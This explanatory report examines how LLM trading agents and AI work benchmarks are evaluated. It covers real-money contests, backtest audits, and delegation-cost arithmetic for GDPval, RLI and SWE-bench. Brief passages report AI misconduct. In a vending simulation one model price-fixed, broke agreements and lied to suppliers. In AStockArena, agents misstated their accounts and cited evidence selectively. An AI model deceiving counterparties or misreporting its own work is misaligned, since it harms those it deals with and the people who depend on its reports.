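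Fees took a large share of the accounts. By 31 October, Qwen had paid $1,565 in fees, almost 16% of its starting balance. It made only 43 trades all season, according to Sina, but it used a lot of leverage, and the exchange charges fees on the whole position, including the borrowed part.

Trading costs had been a bigger problem in Nof1's test runs before launch, when the models traded constantly for tiny gains that the fees wiped out. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades and require a plan for closing each one. Those test runs were also trials, and the final season's results don't show how many there were. But the tuning was meant to help every model, and most still lost money.

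Season 1.5 gave each of eight models $10,000 in each of four contests, or $320,000 in total. The models traded tokens that track US technology stocks and the Nasdaq-100. One contest had baseline rules, one imposed strict loss limits, one showed the models their rivals' standings, and one allowed maximum leverage. Only six of the 32 accounts finished in profit, and their combined value fell by about a third across all 32. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 12.1% across the four contests and 34.6% in the one that showed rivals' standings. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt.

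*Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project that used the data, dates the official season from 20 November to 3 December 2025. The same models also traded under the same rules for eight days before the season and nine days after it, so the published rankings cover less than half of the full record. There is no sign that Nof1 chose the official dates because of the results.

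Season 2 had not started by late November 2026. Sina reports that Nof1 plans a longer contest that includes buy-and-hold and momentum strategies for comparison, which would make the results much easier to interpret. Sina also reports that the season will focus on a model Nof1 is developing itself, so the company would both run the contest and compete in it.

### Contests run by researchers

Academic groups have run longer contests, mostly with simulated money. In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), 21 models each divided an account among 15 large US stocks and cash, and also bet on events through Polymarket, a prediction market. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, in which every combination of four agent designs and five models traded Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether. In *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026),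 13 models traded ten Chinese technology stocks three times a day.

| Contest | Dates | Entrants | Money | Trading costs | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | 18 Oct–3 Nov 2025 | 6 | Real | Real | +22% |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | 20 Nov–3 Dec 2025 | 8 in each of 4 contests | Real | Real | +35% |
| LiveTradeBench, stocks | 18 Aug–24 Oct 2025 | 21 | Simulated | None | +6% |
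| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | 18 Aug–24 Oct 2025 | 21 | Simulated | None | +21% |
| Agent Market Arena | 1 Aug–30 Sep 2025 | 20 on each of 4 assets | Simulated | None | +41% (Tesla) |
| AStockArena | 2 Mar–30 June 2026 | 13 | Simulated | Commission and tax | +11% |

Qian, Peng and colleagues present the 41% return in Agent Market Arena, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, as a success. But buying and holding Tesla over the same period returned 46.9%, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.00. Nobody expects Tesla to have a ratio of 6 over the long run, so a two-month ratio of 6.47 is very weak evidence of the agent's skill. One of the four agent designs returned exactly the same percentage on each asset whichever of the five models it used, so the 20 entrants produced at most 16 different records.

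DeepFund, an earlier live benchmark, was shorter still. Qian, Peng and colleagues criticise it for testing agents on only five US stocks over 24 days, or 24 decisions per stock. Zhang and colleagues report that even the strongest models lost money in it. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes a live currency contest among ten families of models, run by the University of Hong Kong's business school.

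### The best of 21 without skill

LiveTradeBench published every entrant's Sharpe ratio, so readers can check how much of the winner's result could be due to luck. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 won the stock contest with an annualized ratio of 2.64.

Over 50 trading days, luck gives the annualized Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of √(252 ÷ 50), or about 2.2. The expected-maximum formula puts the best of 21 entrants about 1.92 standard deviations above the average. If the entrants had been independent and had no skill, the expected best ratio would have been about 4.3, well above the actual winner's.

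That threshold is too high, however, because the entrants could hold only cash and the same 15 stocks, so their accounts mostly rose and fell together. The 21 ratios averaged 1.43, partly because the market rose, and had a standard deviation of only 0.63. If no model was better than any other, the best of them should have had a ratio of about 1.43 + 1.92 × 0.63 = 2.64, which is the ratio GPT-4.1 got.

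The match to two decimals is a coincidence. The calculation can't rule out skill, because any real differences between the models would also contribute to the 0.63 spread. It shows only that the winner didn't stand out from the group. Luck alone would produce that spread if the correlation between the entrants' daily returns were about 0.92, which is plausible for portfolios drawn from the same 15 stocks.

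Other results also point to luck. All 21 models made money on stocks, gaining 3.6% on average, but the S&P 500 rose about 5% in the same weeks. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money, including GPT-4.1, which lost 34%. The models' Sharpe ratios in the two markets were almost uncorrelated.

Yu and colleagues argue that the agents were not guessing at random, because replaying each agent's portfolio a few days late lowered returns, by about 2% on Polymarket. In the stock contest, however, a two-day delay raised returns very slightly, so there is no sign that the stock trades were well timed.

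### Auditing the decisions

AStockArena's returns have the same weakness, since 82 trading days are too few to tell 13 models apart. Returns ranged from −3.6% to +10.8%, compared with 1.7% for holding the ten stocks in equal amounts. One model, GPT-5.1, never traded.

Liu and colleagues therefore also checked how the agents made their decisions. They compared each agent's report with the orders it sent, the trades that went through and the news available at the time. They looked for reports that didn't match the trades, distorted or missing evidence, false statements about the account, and unexplained reversals. Of the 1,070 decision points where an agent traded and people assessed the trade, 73% had at least one gap, meaning a confirmed fault or something the records couldn't verify.

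Most of the gaps concerned evidence. In a typical case, an agent justified a purchase by citing a company's revenue growth but ignored the large losses reported in the same document. Some models also frequently made errors about their accounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made wrong or unverifiable claims about its account at 49% of its decision points. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the highest return, had at least one gap at 68% of its decision points.

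An audit like this gets much more information out of a short contest, because it tests hundreds of decisions, and a lucky price movement can't hide a false statement. But a human trader's notes might also leave out relevant facts, so the 73% doesn't show that agents are unusually careless. It's also unclear how much the gaps lowered returns. When Liu and colleagues replayed the contest without the trades that had evidence gaps, the average return of the 12 active models rose by 8.9 percentage points. But removing trades changes how much stock an account holds, which could itself raise or lower the return. A fairer test would compare this result with a replay that removes the same number of trades at random.

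### The DXRG record

The largest record of agents trading for customers comes from DX Research Group (DXRG), a company that builds them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that DXRG operated. The company's staff wrote the paper, so outsiders depend on its account. DXRG has published summary statistics but keeps the raw records private because they identify users.

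The first system ran for 21 days, from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Customers put real ether into 3,505 vaults, which are accounts on a blockchain. In each vault, an agent based on a Qwen model traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that people buy mainly to speculate. The median vault ended with 49.2% of what its owner had put in, and 16% of vaults made a profit.

Each swap cost 2.3%, so buying a coin and selling it again cost about 4.5%. Swapping a whole account 30 times would halve it even if prices never moved. The agents also crowded into the same trades. On 1 March, 1,544 vaults bought the same coin within an hour. The vaults therefore amount to far fewer than 3,505 independent tests, and a different three weeks might have produced a very different median.

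Owners as a group withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, even though the median customer lost about half (the 0.492 figure). Both can be true if large vaults lost much less than small ones, because the 92% is weighted by deposit size.

The second system has let users create their own agents since June 2026, and between 500 and 599 existed by mid-August. They trade perpetual futures, mostly in simulated accounts of $10,000 that follow live prices, though a few users trade real money. As a group, these agents also lost money. Over four days in August, they made a profit on 41% of their round trips, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders on the same exchange. Of the agents active that week, 15% were in profit, compared with 53% of the retail accounts.

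DXRG changed its fee twice, from 4.5 bp per trade to 14.5 and then to 5.5, so profits from different weeks weren't comparable. Barton and colleagues recalculated everything at 5.5 bp, which put the fleet's loss by 26 July at $217,000, most of it simulated money. Without any fee, the fleet would still have lost $148,000, so about two thirds of the loss came from the trades themselves.

The loss would probably have been larger on the real exchange. The simulator filled every order at the current price, with no slippage, and charged no funding. It also let losing positions run about twice as far as the real exchange would before forcibly closing them. Traders can either pay or receive funding, but about 78% of the agents' positions were bets on a rise, and in crypto the traders making those bets usually pay.

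The comparison with retail traders is weaker evidence than the loss itself. The retail sample included only accounts holding between $1,000 and $100,000, which leaves out people who had already lost nearly everything. The agents also bet on rising prices more often than the retail traders did, so a falling market would have hurt them more. Under Barton and colleagues' own rule, each trading day counts as one observation, so the 353 round trips provide only four observations.

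The researchers learned that rule from their own mistakes, and the paper retracts three of their earlier findings. One, an apparent advantage from slow prices in some contracts, came from a timestamp error. The other two identified a single profitable group of agents, and both failed when the researchers checked which dates each group had traded on. In another analysis, a p-value went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as they rechecked it. Even groups of agents with identical prompts finished about $3,500 apart.

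After these corrections, none of the 23 groups, divided by trading style, prompt or starting date, had a reliable profit. The best group averaged 22.6 bp, with an interval from −0.2 to 47.0 bp. The best of 23 groups will often come this close to a reliable profit by luck, so reporting only that group would be misleading.

The main results are more credible because a company has little reason to invent losses for its own product. The paper's recommendations deserve more caution. The paper concludes that switching between leading models brings no measurable gain, and that developers should improve the software around the model and then train on trading records, but DXRG builds that software and owns a large collection of those records.

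### The case for live contests

Nof1 defends real-money contests by arguing that simulated trading can't reproduce everything that goes wrong with real orders. One example is adverse selection, in which an order fills most easily when a better-informed trader wants to take the other side. The simulated contests above leave this out. Real orders on a public exchange also let outsiders check that each trade happened, and Nof1 publishes the models' prompts and reasoning. A company can hide a bad backtest more easily than a public season in which four of six models lost at least 30%.

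Nof1 admits that its first season was too short and had too few results for firm conclusions, and says that the rankings changed between runs. It does, however, stand by its observations of behaviour, such as how often each model trades, how much it borrows and whether it ever bets on falling prices. These patterns were much the same in its test runs and the live season, and a contest with hundreds of trades can measure them far better than skill. They also matter to customers, because an agent that trades 1,418 times in two weeks will incur heavy trading costs regardless of skill.

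Contests could still underestimate what agents can do. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the same agents should do better inside a top hedge fund, with private research and better execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has found no AI trading bot with a lasting edge, but he expects that anyone who builds one will keep quiet. If he is right, public contests will mostly attract agents that don't yet have a lasting edge.

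## What audits of published trading-agent studies found

Most published trading agents have never been in a live contest, and the evidence for them is a backtest. In 2026, several researchers reviewed these studies and found that roughly half deduct any trading costs and very few correct for the number of strategies tried.

### Zhang's count of 75 trading tests

Zhang (2026), who also built the search system in *Hard to Fool*, audited 91 papers in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*. Zhang pre-registered the audit by fixing the list of papers, the ten questions to answer about each, the analysis script and five predictions before starting, which made it hard to adjust the questions after seeing the answers. Sixteen of the papers had no trading test, so the table covers the other 75.

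| Question | Answer | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading costs | None deducted | 38 | 51% |
| | Flat rate | 30 | 40% |
| | Spread, impact or borrowing modelled from data | 7 | 9% |
| Model memory | Not discussed | 30 | 40% |
| | Acknowledged but not controlled | 24 | 32% |
| | Test after the training cutoff | 14 | 19% |
| | Live test | 6 | 8% |
| | Model trained only on earlier text | 1 | 1% |
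| Number of trials | Not discussed | 39 | 52% |
| | Mentioned without a count | 6 | 8% |
| | Count reported | 23 | 31% |
| | Result adjusted for the number of trials | 7 | 9% |

The median test window was 12 months, and 18 papers tested on six months or less. Thirteen papers report a Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, with a median of 2.0. The best of about 25 worthless strategies tested over 12 months would, on average, have the same Sharpe ratio.

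Only five papers deducted costs, controlled for model memory and reported a trial count. About four would have done all three if using one practice made a paper no more likely to use the others, so there is little sign of a group of careful researchers who follow all three.

Three of Zhang's five predictions failed. Zhang expected fewer than 10% of papers to report a trial count and fewer than 5% to adjust for it, but 40% did one or the other and 9% adjusted. However, 13 of the 23 reported counts covered only reruns with different random seeds, which don't show how much searching was done. Excluding those counts, 17 papers (23%) disclosed their search or corrected for it, so the prediction still fails.

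Zhang also predicted that Sharpe ratios would be higher in papers with shorter test periods and in papers that ignore costs. Neither pattern was statistically significant, but only 13 papers could be used. The median ratio was 1.62 in the 11 papers that modelled costs and 3.46 in the two that didn't. With only two papers that ignored costs, the cost comparison could reach significance only if their Sharpe ratios ranked first and second, or first and third. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether either pattern exists.

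The prediction that test windows would be short held up. So did the prediction that most papers whose test might overlap the model's training data would fail to control for it, with 50 of 51 failing. That 98% overstates the problem because a paper that tested live or after the cutoff would normally not be among the 51, so hardly any of those could have passed. A more useful figure is that 21 of all 75 papers, or 28%, used some control. Zhang didn't look up cutoffs that the papers left out, so some of the 29 papers with an unknown cutoff may also have no overlap.

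Language models read the papers and had to support their answers with quotations of 5 to 30 words. A script confirmed that each quotation appeared in the paper. A second coder then reviewed 18 randomly chosen papers without seeing the first answers. The two coders agreed on costs in all 18 papers, and on model memory and trial counts in 16.

As Zhang points out, the script can't tell whether the model understood the passage. It also does little to support the main finding, because a paper that never mentions costs contains nothing to quote. The second coder's agreement is better evidence for that finding, although 18 agreements in a row are still compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 15%.

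Zhang sells research tools in this area, which is a commercial reason to find serious problems in the field. But Zhang reported the failed predictions and published the codes, quotations and script, so anyone can recheck the counts. The choice of papers is harder to check, because they came from a curated collection of 233 rather than a systematic search.

### Stricter tests of fewer papers

Xu and colleagues examined 18 papers more closely. They judged each on six threats: the timing of information, model memory, the choice of stocks, trading costs, selection among configurations, and whether the results cover different market conditions. Only 88 of the 108 judgments applied, since some papers were simulations or proposals without real trading results. In their table, they rated a paper's handling of a threat as adequate in only six of the 88 cases, all for market conditions, and in their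 text they accepted only four of those.

A paper passed the cost criterion only if it quantified a commission and at least one other cost, such as slippage or funding, in every relevant experiment. None of the 14 eligible papers passed. Seven gave some information about costs and seven gave none.

To pass on selection, a paper had to separate the choice of configuration from the final test or correct for the number of trials. It also had to repeat the complete run at least three times and report the spread. None of the 16 eligible papers met both requirements, although 15 did something relevant, such as running a significance test or repeating the run a few times. Xu and colleagues found no deflated Sharpe ratio, PBO or other correction for multiple trials in any of the 16.

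The auditors chose the papers by hand to cover different designs and refined their criteria as they went, so their counts can't be read as rates for the whole field. They also judged only what each paper reports, and a paper could document its costs perfectly and still have a bug in its simulator.

Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, coded 30 studies from January 2023 to May 2026. They could recover some treatment of costs or turnover in 14 studies, the lowest count of the five features they summarised, compared with 26 for the timing of trades and 18 for released code, data or similar material. All 14 got only a "partial" mark for costs. According to Zhang, a later version of the paper withholds these counts until the authors have validated them, so they are provisional.

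Yao and Zheng also showed how trading costs can change a result. They applied a fixed trading rule, which imitates a cautious language model without using one, to ten large US stocks from January 2023 to June 2024. The rule gained 147% before costs, 131% at 10 bp per dollar traded and 108% at 25 bp, while buy-and-hold gained 120%. It therefore beat buy-and-hold only if costs were below about 17 bp, which a reader who saw only the 147% couldn't have known.

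### Why the counts differ

*Agentic Trading* gives the most favourable figures. In its revised version, 47 of the 80 trading studies covered report transaction costs. The 1 in 19 mentioned earlier covers only the studies from its first search, which ended in March 2026. Of the 61 studies from a later search, 46 report them.

The survey warns against reading this increase as rapid improvement by researchers. It searched several databases for the first group of studies but only one for the second. It also audited part of its coding of the first group, but coded the second in a single pass. Reporting of time splits and stock lists rose just as steeply between the groups, while reporting of how orders were executed stayed at about 58%. A change in search or coding methods could easily produce this pattern.

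The audits agree much better once their lenient and strict questions are separated.

| Audit | Studies judged | Some treatment of costs | Strictest cost test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 75 | 37 (49%) | 7 (9%) |
| *Agentic Trading* | 80 | 47 (59%) | No such test |
| Yao and Zheng | 30 | 14 (47%) | 0 |
| Xu and colleagues | 14 | 7 (50%) | 0 |

Both audits found that about half of the studies account for costs in some way. Their results on the strict cost test are also compatible, though 9% of papers passed in Zhang's audit and none did in Xu and colleagues'. If 9% of all papers passed, a random sample of 14 would contain no passing paper about a quarter of the time, and Xu and colleagues' test was harder because it applied to every experiment, not only the main one. The same reasoning applies to corrections for many trials, which Zhang found in 9% of papers and Xu and colleagues in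 none of 16.

Some of the remaining difference is disagreement about the same papers. Xu and colleagues judged the cost reporting of seven papers that Yao and Zheng also judged. They agreed that five reported nothing, but Xu and colleagues found partial information in CryptoTrade and FinAgent, where Yao and Zheng found none. CryptoTrade does charge a proportional fee, so Yao and Zheng's zero looks too harsh there. Because the audits share papers, they are not fully independent evidence about the field.

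Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) report much lower figures in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*. They checked 164 papers from major conferences for discussion of five biases, including neglected costs. No more than 28% of the papers discussed any one of the biases, and only two papers (1.2%) discussed survivorship bias. But the review covered finance papers of all kinds, and a paper about summarising earnings calls has little reason to discuss trading costs.

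Even the studies that include trading costs mostly use assumed figures. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, reports that researchers almost never measure the price impact of orders placed by language models. They also rarely measure implementation shortfall, the gap between the price when the agent decides to trade and the price it gets.

### Rerunning published agents

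Finding out how much a return would shrink under a better test requires rerunning the agents, because it can't be worked out from counts of missing information. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* introduced FINSABER, a framework for doing this, and applied it to FinMem and FinAgent, two agents with public code.

The researchers first tested FinMem on the period its developers had used, October 2022 to April 2023. They added a small commission and ran the agent on two OpenAI models.

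| Stock | FinMem as published | Rerun, GPT-4o mini | Rerun, GPT-4o | Buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +61.8% | +19.9% | +5.3% | −20.5% |
| Netflix | +36.4% | +32.5% | +16.2% | +43.1% |
| Amazon | +4.9% | +2.8% | −20.1% | −13.3% |
| Microsoft | +23.3% | −7.1% | +12.8% | +21.2% |

All eight reruns of FinMem did worse than the published result. Some drop was likely, because FinMem's developers had reported the best of three risk settings for each stock. The reruns also used a different model from the original, so choosing the best setting may not explain the whole drop. FinMem still easily beat buy-and-hold on Tesla, whose stock fell.

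A more dramatic version of the Microsoft result has been wrongly attributed to FINSABER's own tests. Nguyen and Pham write that FinMem's return on the stock turned from +23% to −22% when FINSABER retested it under controlled conditions. FINSABER's researchers copied the −22% from the paper that introduced FinCon, a rival system whose developers included several of FinMem's own. That paper had used FinMem as a comparison, over a window that ended two months later.

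The two extra months can't explain the reversal either. To go from +23% to −22%, the account would have had to lose 37% between April and June, but the longer run never fell more than 29% from its peak. The two runs must have differed before April, perhaps because of the model or the settings. This is good evidence that FinMem's results are unstable, but it doesn't measure the effect of trading costs or a longer test.

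FINSABER's main test covers 2004 to 2024 and more than 100 stocks. Each year, the researchers picked new stocks from the S&P 500 as it stood at the time, including companies that were later delisted. They used four selection methods, one of which was to pick five stocks at random. With random picks, buying and holding the stocks had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem.

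FinAgent did best on stocks that had recently risen, returning 14.0% a year against 9.9% for holding them, but its Sharpe ratio was lower, at 0.10 against 0.38. Its estimated alpha on these stocks was 6.6% a year, which would be very good if it were real. The p-value was 0.35, however, so even twenty years of data were not enough to distinguish the alpha from luck.

FinAgent and FinMem were too cautious when the market rose. In years when the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, buy-and-hold had a Sharpe ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. Both agents also did worse than buy-and-hold when the index fell by at least 20%, but 2008 seems to be the only such year in the test, so this is weak evidence about how they handle crashes.

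The models had probably read about much of this period in training. The researchers argue that this could only have helped the agents, which makes their poor results more convincing. That is mostly right, although Glasserman and Lin's study of headlines suggests that what a model remembers about a company can also hurt its performance. A bigger limitation is that FINSABER tested only two designs, from 2023 and 2024, using models that are now old, so newer agents might do better. Long tests are also expensive, and the model fees for the main experiments alone came to about $700.

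### What the audits can't tell us

A strategy may be profitable even if the study leaves out trading costs, especially if the agent rarely trades, and a developer who never reported a trial count may have tried only one strategy. Zhang states that the audit shows that most of the published evidence couldn't reveal whether these strategies fail, not that they do fail.

The published studies are also a skewed sample of what researchers have tried. *Agentic Trading* notes that few papers report failed prompts, abandoned designs or agents that got worse in live use. The average published result is therefore probably better than the average attempt, but nobody can calculate how much better from the papers.

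None of these audits covers trading firms' private systems. If Izydorczyk is right, a firm with a profitable agent would keep it secret, and a firm whose agent lost money would have little reason to disclose the loss.

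## Benchmarks of paid work and running a business

About half of the published trading studies leave out trading costs. Benchmarks of paid work tend to leave out the costs of checking the agent's output and redoing the jobs it failed. The benchmark's builder also chooses the jobs, and that choice can change the score more than luck does.

### What it costs to delegate a task

Suppose a task costs $200 to do by hand. An agent attempts it for $5, a person spends $40 worth of time reviewing the result, and someone redoes each failure by hand.

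Expected cost = agent + review + (1 − success rate) × cost by hand

At a 60% success rate, the expected cost is 5 + 40 + 0.4 × 200 = $125 per task, a saving of $75. A benchmark that adds up the prices of completed tasks would report a value of $120 per task, because it leaves out the $45 that the employer pays on every attempt, including failures.

The breakeven success rate is $45 divided by $200, or 22.5%. Below that, delegation loses money. At 20%, for instance, the employer spends $205 on average on a $200 task. Even a free model would lower the breakeven rate only to 20%, while halving the review cost would lower it to 12.5%.

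The formula assumes that a failed attempt is worthless. If the reviewer could repair failures for $100 each, the saving would be $115. The formula also assumes that human work isn't reviewed. If the employer also spends $40 reviewing human work, doing the task by hand costs $240, and the agent saves $99. But the formula assumes that the reviewer catches every failure, and a missed one can cost far more than $200.

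### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this calculation for professional work in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks, such as preparing a price quote for a hospital supplier's client. OpenAI picked 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, choosing those whose combined wages are high and whose work is mostly done on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. The benchmark leaves out physical work and anything that needs proprietary software, personal data or conversations with colleagues.

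Experts compare unlabeled deliverables from a model and a professional, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Patwardhan and colleagues sampled each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each sample, so the headline score is an average, not a best run.

According to the cost calculation in an appendix, doing a task by hand cost $361 on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, or $86. Running GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, which makes it 474 times cheaper than a professional if nobody checks its work. But GPT-5 won only 39% of the time. Including review and redoing the other 61% of tasks by hand, the expected cost was 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307, which is only 1.18 times cheaper. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so delegating to it would have cost more than doing the work by hand.

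These figures depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Other experts rated the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost and judged about 29% bad or catastrophic and 23% better than the professional's, so roughly half were usable but weaker. If a client rejected only the bad or catastrophic ones, someone would have to redo about 18% of all tasks, and the cost would fall to about $151.

Catastrophic failures made up about 3% of the losing deliverables, or just under 2% of all tasks. If reviewers missed one in five of these failures and each missed failure cost the client $15,000, the losses would cancel the whole saving of $54 per task.

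Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate that retrying until GPT-5 succeeds would make the work 1.63 times cheaper, assuming that each retry has the same 39% chance of success. They think this estimate understates the benefit, because people improve their prompts as they go. But a model that can't do a task at all will keep failing it, and each failure costs another $86 to review, so the estimate holds only for tasks that the model fails by chance.

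The case for newer models is stronger. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%. With the same human costs, that would save $131 per task if the client rejects the ties and $181 if the client accepts them, before subtracting the cost of using the model.

Brand and Burnham also found a form of look-ahead. About 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for a forecast-style analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

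The research firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark, *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, in which models compete against each other instead of against professionals. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, and Claude Fable 5.2 is sixth with 1830. On the usual Elo scale, a 36-point lead means winning about 55% of the time, and each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points. The scale is anchored to another model, so the ratings don't measure how often a client would accept the work. The firm lists the cost per task next to each rating but doesn't adjust the rating for it.

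### Freelance jobs with real prices

SWE-Lancer, another OpenAI benchmark, uses prices that clients paid. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it contains over 1,400 software jobs from the freelance website Upwork, worth more than $1 million in total. In some, the agent writes code that must pass automated tests, which engineers have checked three times. In others, the agent acts as a manager choosing among several proposals, and it succeeds if it picks the one the real manager chose.

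The best early model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 26.2% of the coding jobs and 44.9% of the management ones, and "earned" $403,000. That is about 40% of the available money, much closer to its pass rate on management jobs, so most of the dollars probably came from picking proposals. Guessing among four proposals would be right a quarter of the time, whereas random code would earn nothing. The total also leaves out the cost of running the model and the cost to clients of the failed jobs. These scores date from early 2025 and are weak evidence about current models.

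The Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers a wider range of freelance work, including 3D models, architectural drawings, animation and music. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past projects from freelancers and kept 240, with a combined price of about $144,000. Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

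Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. Leaving them out lowers the score. They also left out work that needs a team, contact with the client or weeks of waiting to see whether it succeeded. That work would probably be hard for an agent, so leaving it out probably raises the score. The benchmark doesn't show which exclusion has the larger effect.

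At launch, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Grok 4 completed five, so the difference in rank meant almost nothing. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720, an average of $287 each, which is less than half the average price of all the projects. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 in two setups, and it completed four projects in one and two in the other. They disclose both results and use the better one in their main results.

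The RLI also has a measure called autoflation, the percentage fall in the total cost of its projects if a buyer used the cheapest acceptable deliverable for each. The calculation includes an agent's cost when it succeeds. When it fails, the calculation uses the freelancer's price and leaves out the cost of the attempt and of reviewing it. In the $200 example, the agent's saving under autoflation would be 0.6 × 195 = $117, not $75. Autoflation also uses the best agent for each project, although a real buyer would have to pay for several attempts and check them all to find the one that worked.

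Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the rise comes from a more generous setup. The first agents cost $2.34 per project on average, and many had a one-hour limit. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, professional software, a second agent that criticised their work, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Better models probably still explain much of the rise, because Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements to the setup, according to Brand and Burnham.

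The average project cost about $600, so a 15.8% success rate is worth about $95 per attempt if the completed projects are of average price. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, delegating all of them would lose money even if reviewing its work cost nothing. If the projects it completed were as cheap as those Manus completed, the breakeven bill would be only about $45 per attempt. A sensible buyer, however, would delegate only the kinds of work the agent usually gets right, and the average success rate doesn't show which those are.

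### Running a shop

Vending-Bench measures something closer to a trading return. In this benchmark from Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested whether agents stay coherent over long periods, and found that their performance often deteriorated although each step was simple. Version 2 lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

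It isn't clear whether the cost of running the model was deducted from that balance. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a short online summary, states that the agent starts with $500 and outputs 60 to 100 million tokens per run, and that its instructions mention a price of $100 per million tokens. At that price, a run would cost $6,000 to $10,000. A balance of $11,000 would therefore be excellent if the simulation had already deducted that cost and poor if it hadn't.

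In a 2026 version of the vending simulation, several agents ran competing machines on the same street and could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. This balance can't be compared with single-machine scores because it depends on what the rivals did. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), the winner signed price-fixing agreements, broke 11 agreements in all, and lied to suppliers. A real company that did this would risk prosecution and lose suppliers, so a bank balance that leaves out those costs is an incomplete measure of return.

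*AutoVend* (2026) lists similar simulations by other researchers. Merchant-Bench and StoreBench each simulate one online store, E-Commerce Bench simulates up to four that share a warehouse, and RetailBench simulates a supermarket. Most score agents mainly by how much money they end up with. Business Arena also attributes gains and losses to particular actions, much as TradeLens does for trading agents.

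In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model called Claudius run a small real-world shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with instructions to make a profit. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase and that the shop expanded to New York and London.

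Results from a real shop don't depend on a simulator's assumptions. But there was only one business, and Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions throughout, so nobody can tell which change helped. Customer behavior changed too, because employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. A manager agent that Anthropic added cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds and doubled store credits, and Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the manager.

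Anthropic doesn't say whether the profits are after staff time or the cost of running the model. People delivered goods, stocked shelves and got the agents out of awkward deals. In one message, the manager agent reported revenue of $2,649 for the quarter so far. At the 50% margin it demanded, that would leave about $1,300, or 26 hours of work at $50 an hour, so a few hours of help a week would use up the profit.

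### Passing the test and doing usable work

The success rate in the delegation formula should be the share of work that someone can use, which automatic grading often overstates. The best evidence comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automated tests check it.

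METR paid four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of these problems. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI fixes that passed the automatic tests weren't good enough to accept. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests (standard error 2.7).

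In the $200 example, suppose the 60% is the share of tasks that pass automatic tests, and only half of those are usable. The true success rate is then 30%, and the saving falls from $75 to $15.

That is probably too pessimistic for software. Some of the rejected fixes worked but had poor style, which a maintainer can often fix easily. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. But METR made the review more lenient by asking maintainers to ignore missing tests.

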